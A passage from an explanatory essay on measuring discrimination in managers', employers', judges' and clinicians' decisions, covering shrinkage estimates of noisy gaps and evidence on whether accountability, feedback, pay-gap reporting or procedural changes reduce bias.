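A manager who approves 27 of 50 men and 22 of 50 women has a gap of 10 points, but the standard error is also about 10 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −10 to 30. A fair manager would have a gap of at least 10 points in either direction about a third of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many decisions, so reducing it to 2.5 points takes 800 per group, or 16 years at 100 decisions a year across both groups.

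Ranking managers by their measured gaps is therefore a bad idea. The top of the list would mostly contain people with few decisions and bad luck. A better method is to pull each manager's figure towards the average for all managers, and to pull harder when the figure is less precise:

best estimate = *w* × own gap + (1 − *w*) × average gap

*w* = (true spread)² / ((true spread)² + (standard error)²)

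The true spread is the standard deviation of managers' real gaps. The company can't observe it directly but can estimate it by subtracting the variance due to noise from the variance of the measured gaps. If the measured gaps have a standard deviation of 11.2 points and each has a standard error of 10, the estimated true spread is √(125 − 100) = 5 points.

Suppose the average gap is 4 points and one manager's measured gap is 14. With 50 decisions per group, *w* is 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2, so the best estimate for that manager is 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 4 = 6 points. If the real gaps follow a bell curve, this estimate has a margin of about 9 points in either direction, so the company couldn't be confident that the manager favours men at all. With 800 decisions per group, *w* would be 0.8 and the estimate would be 12 points.

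### Grading employers

Kline and colleagues had the same problem with companies, although they had sent up to 1,000 applications to each. Their 2024 report card measured the gap as a proportion, so a company that rarely contacts anyone wouldn't seem fair just because its gap was small in percentage points. Among the 97 companies with enough data, the average gap was about 0.095 (roughly 10% more contacts for White names), and the average standard error was 0.104. At 21 companies, applications with Black names got more contacts, but chance could easily explain this.

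They used a more flexible version of the formula above, which allows for a few companies with very large gaps and assumes that no company favours Black applicants. They then gave companies grades instead of exact ranks, and counted a wrong ranking four times as heavily as a right one. If they were comparing only two companies, they would therefore rank one above the other only when they were at least 80% confident in the order.

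Most companies got the middle of three grades. Two got the worst grade, with an average penalty against Black names of about 24%, and fourteen got the best, with an average of about 3%. Kline and colleagues expected the grades to put about 4% of all pairs of companies in the wrong order. AutoNation had the largest measured gap, but Genuine Parts, a parts seller with the sixth-largest gap, ranked as the most discriminatory because its gap was measured more precisely.

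A company's grade also depends on which average its estimate is pulled towards. Discrimination varied a lot by industry, so Kline and colleagues made a second report card that took industry into account. Its four grades explained an estimated 70% of the differences between companies, up from 25% for the first report card. Disney's measured gap slightly favoured Black names, but the standard error was twice as large as the gap. The first report card put Disney in the middle. The second gave it the worst grade because the jobs sampled were mostly in its shops and other retailers discriminated heavily.

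This probably makes the grades more accurate on average, but it disadvantages a company that differs from its competitors. A manager in a department with a large gap could object for the same reason. The method is reasonable for deciding where to investigate further, but much less so for deciding whom to punish.

The estimates seem to measure something lasting. In their earlier paper, Kline and colleagues used the first three rounds of applications to predict companies' racial gaps in the last two. The predictions correlated at about 0.7 with the later gaps after allowing for noise. An organisation could test its figures for managers by checking whether one year's gaps predict the next year's.

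### Models fitted to past decisions

*Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020) argues that discrimination is very hard to detect when people make the decisions. The paper accepts that algorithms can make discrimination worse, but argues that they are easier to examine because they have to be far more specific than people usually are. The same reasoning applies to a model trained to predict what managers decided. A manager who rejected a woman can't reliably report what he would have done with an otherwise identical man. But the company can run her file through the model twice, changing only her sex, and compare the results, then do the same for thousands of other files.

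The main objection is that such a model is a sophisticated form of adjusted gap, with the same weaknesses. If the managers saw samples of applicants' work that never entered the records, the model may attribute the effect of the samples to sex. It can also miss a real bias if postcode and race are closely correlated. The model may then learn the managers' racial bias as a rule about postcodes, so that changing an applicant's race makes little difference to its prediction. A company that lets the model make its decisions will also repeat whatever bias the managers had.

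In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted models to 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, about whether to release people without requiring cash bail. For each magistrate, they found all the simple decision trees (short sequences of yes-or-no questions) that fitted the decisions about equally well, then looked for cases that none of the trees could explain.

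These decisions made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's total. When the researchers read the hearing records for a sample, every case involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. Someone who had only the database might have attributed these decisions to prejudice or whim.

Small decision trees predicted between 75% and 100% of each magistrate's decisions once the unexplained cases were excluded. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because excluding cases the models got wrong was bound to raise it, and always predicting that a defendant would not be released without cash bail would have been right 82.5% of the time across the full dataset.

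The magistrates also seemed to follow different rules. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result about 76% of the time, while different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. But the overall release rate was 17.5%, and two magistrates who each released that share of defendants at random would agree about 71% of the time. The matched cases therefore probably weren't typical, and 55% isn't a good estimate of agreement across all bail hearings.

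The study was mainly about consistency, not racial bias. A county using such models to look for racial bias would first have to record more of what magistrates hear, because an unrecorded fact that is more common in one group can look just like bias against that group.

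## What organisations do when shown the bias in their decisions

Organisations that find a gap between groups in their decisions are usually advised to hold managers accountable, either by making them justify their decisions or by telling them that someone will review those decisions. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) tested this advice at a company where 3,266 managers rated 17,149 employees. The researchers found no evidence that accountability narrowed the gap in ratings between White employees and those from racial minorities.

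They doubt that the sample was too small or that managers weren't paying attention. In an online experiment, similar wording did change people's decisions. Accountability also worked in an older experiment. In *The Role of Accountability in Suppressing Managers' Preinterview Bias*, Ford, Gambino and colleagues (2004) gave White sales managers identical résumés from an invented White or Black applicant. The managers recommended the White applicant more strongly, but those who felt accountable suppressed this bias by rating the Black applicant's credentials higher.

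Rating a stranger may be different from rating a colleague. A manager who has only a résumé can easily raise a score. After a year of working with someone, the same manager has a firm opinion and plenty of examples to support it, so a manager who has to justify a rating may defend it well without changing it. The managers also rated only about five employees each, too few for even a conscientious manager to notice a small bias in their own ratings.

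Another possibility is that much of the gap didn't come from the managers' judgement. If minority employees got worse assignments or less help from colleagues, a fair manager might still rate their work lower, and accountability would have little bias to correct.

### Reviewing pay decisions

*Accounting for the Gap* (Castilla, 2015), an earlier study with a more encouraging result, followed the pay of almost 9,000 employees at a large private company before and after senior management introduced accountability and transparency. Before the change, women, ethnic minorities and employees born outside the United States got smaller performance-based rewards than US-born White men with the same performance scores, and the gap shrank afterwards. Quartz explains that in Castilla's research, accountability means making a person or group responsible for reviewing pay and promotion decisions, and transparency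 means stating the criteria and, where possible, publishing the results.

Castilla compared one company with its own past, so other changes at the company could explain part of the improvement. The 2026 experiment is better evidence about cause and effect. But the two studies also tested accountability on different decisions, which may matter more than the difference in method.

Suppose two employees both score 4 out of 5, but one gets a 5% raise and the other 3%. A reviewer can find that discrepancy in a spreadsheet and ask about it. If a manager gives one employee a 4 and the other a 3, the reviewer can't tell from the records whether the second employee deserved a 4. Reviewers can easily check raises against ratings, but they usually have nothing to check the ratings against, so a pay review doesn't correct any bias in the ratings.

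### Showing managers their own record

Managers who know that someone will review their decisions may still not know which way they are biased. In *Does Information on Past Choices Affect Diversity in Hiring and Promotions?*, Flory, Leibbrandt and Stoddard gave managers in a large technology division figures on their own past hires and promotions. While a manager was filling a vacancy, the company's routine emails included a link to the share of these who were women or people of colour. Some managers also saw their peers' figures. Others saw both sets of figures and read that their supervisor could see them too.

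Among candidates who reached an interview, managers who got no figures were up to 2.9 percentage points less likely to make an offer to a non-White candidate than to a White one. Showing managers their own figures raised a non-White candidate's chance of being hired by 1.8 points, and showing them their peers' figures as well raised it by 2.0. Both results are statistically significant only at the 10% level. The message about the supervisor, the treatment closest to ordinary accountability, isn't among those that closed the racial gap.

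The same information made managers less likely to hire women. Without it, they were 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points more likely to hire a woman than a man. Women's chance of being hired fell by 2.6 points when managers saw their own figures, and by 3.2 points when they also saw their peers' figures and read that their supervisor could see the figures. This left men about 0.9 to 2.3 points ahead. Managers seem to have overcorrected, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that they corrected by the right amount.

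Flory and colleagues had predicted that managers would move away from their past pattern. But a share of past hires doesn't measure bias, so it is odd that managers who favoured women would learn from the figures that they had done so. If 20% of a manager's applicants are women and 30% of the hires are, women have done better than men, but the manager sees only "30% women" and could easily conclude the opposite. An adjusted gap would have been more informative. The paper is still a draft, and its results need repeating before a company relies on them.

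### Laws that make firms report pay gaps

Some governments require firms to measure their pay gaps. A Danish law passed in 2006 made firms above a certain size give employees pay statistics broken down by sex. In *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (2022), Morten Bennedsen and three colleagues compared firms just large enough to be covered with slightly smaller ones. The law reduced the gap by about 2 percentage points, or 13% of its previous size, mainly because men's pay grew more slowly.

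British employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish their gender pay gaps since 2018. Jack Blundell and colleagues, in *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality* (2025), estimate that the requirement closed nearly a fifth of the gap by slowing men's pay growth. Employers more exposed to public scrutiny seemed to reduce their gaps the most.

To illustrate a change like Denmark's, suppose that men at a firm earn 100 on average and women 85, and that everyone would have got a 10% raise over the next few years. If women get their full raise, to 93.5, but the firm raises men's pay only to about 107.5 instead of 110, the gap falls from 15% to 13% without any woman earning more than she would have otherwise.

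That may still be fair if the men had been overpaid. But the figures British firms publish can't show whether they had been, because the figures compare all men with all women, whatever their jobs. An airline with mostly male pilots and mostly female cabin crew will report a large gap even if it pays every pilot the same. A firm can also improve its figure without correcting any biased decision, for example by outsourcing a low-paid job done mostly by women.

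Reporting doesn't always have even this effect. In Austria, where firms report pay by sex to their employees but not to the public, Andreas Gulyas and colleagues found no clear effect on the pay gap. The Danish figures weren't published either, so lack of publicity doesn't seem to explain the different results.

### Audit and feedback in medicine

Medicine has far more evidence on how professionals respond to data about their own work. In audit and feedback, someone measures how often clinicians follow a standard, such as prescribing the recommended drug, and shows them the result. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2026) reviews 292 randomised trials found in searches up to June 2020.

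In the trials that compared feedback with no feedback, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. For example, clinicians who had been following a guideline for 60 of every 100 patients would follow it for about 63 after feedback. A quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline, and another quarter showed a gain of at least 8.6 points. A meta-analysis that gave larger trials more weight put the average at 6.2 points. *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* reports that the previous edition covered 140 trials and found a median of 4.3 points, so the newer trials haven't made feedback look more effective.

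Feedback worked better when clinicians had more room to improve. It also worked better when it covered the individual rather than the team, came from a respected colleague, and included a plan for what to do next. Comparing clinicians with top performers helped, but comparing them with the average of their peers made no clear difference. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. These are mostly comparisons between different trials, so other differences could explain them. For instance, hospitals might repeat feedback mainly on problems that are hard to fix.

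The advice to give individuals feedback is hard to follow for bias, because the gap between groups in one person's decisions is hard to estimate precisely. *Confronting Disparities* (Gleason, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which ten obstetric clinicians received their own patients' rates of caesareans, haemorrhage and other outcomes by race every two months. The pilot was designed to test whether this was practical and acceptable, not whether it changed care. For outcomes as rare as admission to intensive care, two months of one clinician's figures would be almost entirely noise.

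Bail judges are better suited to individual feedback because each makes many decisions. The Texas magistrates in Manchanda and colleagues' model had made more than 1,000 bail decisions each on average. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Reducing Racial Disparities in Bail Decisions* describes another Texas experiment, which combines feedback for judges with public report cards showing how many people each judge detains, the bail they set and the racial gaps in both.

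Hardly any of the medical trials used feedback to expose unequal treatment. In *Exploring equity in audit and feedback trials*, Ladak, Williams and colleagues (2026) examined 271 articles from the Cochrane review and found only three that reported building equity into the feedback. None of the three did so by showing results by race. The general finding that feedback helps a little therefore comes almost entirely from trials on other problems.

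### Reports by patients' race

The most direct test of such feedback was an earlier study, *Cultural competency training and performance reports to improve diabetes care* (Sequist, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2010), of 124 clinicians at eight health centres in Massachusetts. Some received training and monthly reports on how well Black and White patients' diabetes was controlled, and the others received neither. The table shows the results after a year, in percentages.

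| Measure | Training and reports | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who saw racial disparities across the eight centres | 82 | 59 |
| Clinicians who saw them at their own centre | 70 | 51 |
| Clinicians who saw them among their own patients | 63 | 43 |
| Black patients with blood sugar under control | 48 | 45 |
| Black patients with cholesterol under control | 48 | 49 |
| Black patients with blood pressure under control | 23 | 25 |

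Awareness clearly rose, but none of the differences in Black patients' health was statistically significant. Even after a year of reports, clinicians were more willing to see a problem across all the centres than among their own patients. That looks like the bias blind spot, although some clinicians may have had no gap among their own patients.

The clinicians may have had little bias to correct. According to NEJM Clinician, they were already providing similar care to both groups when the trial began, for example in how often they tested blood sugar. The groups differed in their health outcomes, which also depend on what food and medicine patients can afford.

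Thorlby, Jorgensen and Ayanian (2011), in *Clinicians' Views of an Intervention to Reduce Racial Disparities in Diabetes Outcomes*, interviewed 17 of the clinicians after the intervention. Most accepted that the disparities existed, but they thought they could change only some of the causes, for instance by switching patients to cheaper generic drugs. Some didn't feel able to act on the reports. They wanted additional services, such as nutrition advice suited to their patients' culture.

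*A system‐based intervention to reduce Black‐White disparities* (Cykert, Eng and colleagues, 2019) describes a project at five American cancer centres on the treatment of early-stage lung cancer, which is nearly always fatal within four years if untreated. Teams got quarterly treatment rates by race, as well as a system that alerted a nurse when a patient missed an appointment or had no surgery or radiation scheduled within 90 days. The nurse then helped with problems such as transport or mistrust, or referred the delay to a senior doctor, who raised it with the team.

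| Patients | White patients treated | Black patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier years, all five centres | 78% | 69% |
| Same period, not in the project, two centres | 84% | 79% |
| In the project | 95% | 96.5% |

Nobody assigned these patients at random. Those in the project had agreed to take part and had fewer other illnesses, which makes treatment easier. Cykert and colleagues also left out 11 people who died before treatment and 4 who lost contact. Counting them as untreated would lower the project's overall rate from 96% to about 92%, still well above the other rates.

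The project can't show what the figures by race contributed, because the alerts might have worked just as well without them. White patients' treatment rate also rose by 17 points, and the racial gap can only be small once nearly everyone is treated. But an alert about an unscheduled operation gives staff a much clearer idea of what to do and for whom than a monthly report on blood pressure does.

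### Committees that doubt there is a problem

A promotion committee fully controls the outcome it is supposed to make fair, unlike doctors treating diabetes. *Committees with implicit biases promote fewer women* (Régner, Thinus-Blanc and colleagues, 2019) studied 40 committees that fill elite posts at the CNRS, France's national research agency. Just before the first year's decisions, the committees heard that researchers would study whether selections were biased against women. Afterwards, 414 members took an IAT on gender and science and said why they thought there were fewer women in science. The following year the same committees chose again, with no reminder of the study.

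In both years, the committees on average chose women in proportion to the number who applied. A committee's average IAT score didn't predict its choices by itself. But among committees that gave little weight to barriers such as discrimination, those with higher IAT scores chose relatively fewer women in the second year. Among committees that took such barriers seriously, there was no clear relation between scores and choices.

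Régner and colleagues conclude that committees need educating about gender bias, but their evidence is too weak to support this. Each committee filled about 11 posts a year from about 33 candidates, roughly 12 of them women. If it chose 4 women and 7 men, women would do about as well as men, but if one of the women's places went to a man, women's chance of selection would drop to about two-thirds of men's. The main result (P = 0.028) also depends on adjusting for the first year's choices. Without that adjustment, it was significant for only one of the four measures of the outcome.

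In the first year, committees that blamed discrimination more had chosen relatively fewer women (a correlation of −0.43). But members answered the questionnaire after making those choices, so seeing a list of mostly male winners may have made some of them readier to blame discrimination. Régner and colleagues also measured beliefs that people already had, so their finding might not show how persuading a sceptical committee would affect its choices.

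In response to the finding, the CNRS began offering committee members training on gender stereotypes, and each committee appointed someone to take charge of gender equality, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Biased Evaluation Committees Promote Fewer Women*.

An experiment by Castilla and Stephen Benard also suggests that beliefs about fairness matter. Quartz reports that 445 people with management experience divided bonuses among a company's employees, including a man and a woman with identical records. Those who had read that the company rewarded performance alone gave the man $46 more, while those whose description didn't mention fairness gave the woman $51 more. Neither group treated the two equally, so the promise of fairness seems to have replaced a bias in favour of the woman with a similar one in favour of the man. Quartz instead concludes that the promise produces the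 bias.

### Changing the procedure

An organisation can also change how its managers make decisions without trying to change their beliefs. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Sora Jun and colleagues studied an online platform where customers rated workers from one to five stars. Non-White workers got lower ratings and earned less for the same work. The platform then replaced the stars with a thumbs up or thumbs down, without announcing the change. The researchers report in *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* that the disparities in both ratings and income were no longer observable.

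Suppose 100 customers are satisfied with a White worker and all give five stars. Another 100 are equally satisfied with a non-White worker, but 10 of them give four stars instead of five. The averages are 5.0 and 4.9, which can matter if the platform pays or promotes workers by their rating. If the platform uses thumbs up or down instead, both workers get 100 thumbs up. The customers are as biased as before, but they can no longer express a slight bias through a slightly lower score.

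A coarser scale can also hide a bias, so it matters that workers' pay became more equal and not only their ratings. The platform lost little information, since 85% of customers had been giving five stars anyway, as Murray reports in an article for Rice University's business school. But a thumbs-down is a harsher penalty than a lost star, so the new scale could make things worse where bias is strong enough for customers to rate good work as bad.

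Removing a source of bias doesn't always help. *Can gender and race dynamics in performance appraisals be disrupted?* (Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal, 2025) examines a multinational financial firm where employees rated themselves before their managers rated them. Managers could see the self-ratings, and women of colour rated themselves lowest. In 2016 a software fault hid the self-ratings for a year. Managers' ratings then followed the self-ratings less closely, but the gaps by race and gender stayed the same, apparently because managers relied instead on the previous year's ratings, which came from the old procedure and carried any bias it had produced.

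Managers had no earlier ratings to rely on when they assessed new employees. Harvard Kennedy School, where Bohnet works, reports that new women of colour did notably better when managers couldn't see their self-ratings, and scored about the same as White women and men. Men of colour tended to rate themselves highly, and those who were new lost that advantage when self-ratings were hidden. Bohnet and colleagues call the evidence on newcomers only suggestive. If it holds up, a firm that hides self-ratings should also hide last year's scores until managers have submitted their new ratings.

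Company records sometimes reveal causes that training managers would not fix. Castilla examined ten years of pay and promotion records at one global company and found that women got smaller merit bonuses than men with equal reviews. According to Quartz, the bonuses went to people who asked for them, and women asked far less often. When the company made every earned bonus automatic, the difference disappeared. Google found in its own data that junior women engineers advanced more slowly because they nominated themselves for promotion less often. That gap disappeared after a senior leader told the engineers about it and encouraged them all to apply when they were ready.

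Neither company had a comparison group, and companies are more likely to talk about audits that worked. Still, in the successful cases, the measurement identified a particular step in the process that someone had the power to change. The diabetes reports did not. A gap in overall ratings doesn't show a manager such a step either, which may be why accountability did so little to reduce it.

An organisation also needs to measure again after it changes a procedure. If the financial firm had checked only whether managers were still copying the self-ratings, it would have counted the 2016 fault as a success.
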